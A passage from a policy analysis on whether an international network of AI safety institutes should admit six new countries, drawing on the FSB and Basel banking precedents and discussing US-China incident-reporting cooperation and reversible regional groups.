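Like the 2009 entrants, the six would probably start out short of specialists and reacting to drafts written elsewhere. They could help test models in languages such as Hausa and Portuguese, which the existing members cannot easily do alone. The Network now covers 35 countries, counting every EU member, and the six would raise this to 41, leaving 152 of the UN's 193 members outside. If every member were equally likely to block a proposal, six more would slow the work noticeably. But in Basel the newcomers mostly objected when an incumbent already did,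 and the same may happen here.

What follows, starting with stringency, is conjecture. The six have no frontier companies to protect, and the Network sets no limits they could loosen, so they seem unlikely to weaken a guide to good testing. They might still lead the Network to spend more of its time on access to AI, and the banking record offers no evidence of how likely that is.

Two of the proposals independently suggest working with China on incidents. Thurnherr lists incident definitions as safe to share, and the standards paper names incident response plans as a good subject for Washington and Beijing. Both countries have large developers that would have to report, so a common definition should burden them about equally. But they could still agree on a weak definition. If it covers only incidents that cause at least $100 million in damage, neither government will hear much about the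 smaller accidents that come before a disaster.

The main doubt is whether the United States and China would agree, since they may prefer to discuss incidents in the channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up, without Kenya or France present. If China did join the group, the Network could not easily check what China reported, because associates would not have to accept reviews.

Of these options, we know most about regional groups because the FSB has long experience with them. The Network could expect the same one-way communication and uneven coverage that the FSB has had. Six groups meeting twice a year would also mean 12 meetings for Britain to help organise as the Network's coordinator. Using ASEAN's network and an African institute as two of the groups would save some of that work, provided both have money and staff by then.

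The options also differ in how easily the Network could undo them. Under a consensus rule, a full member can block its own removal, as Russia could in the FSB. Adan and colleagues favour trying out doubtful partners in projects with a fixed end date, so that a failed arrangement can be left to expire. The Network could start a one-year group with China on incidents, and regional groups alongside it, without deciding on full membership. Among the six, India could probably join first, because it already has an institute and would need less help than the others to meet the conditions.
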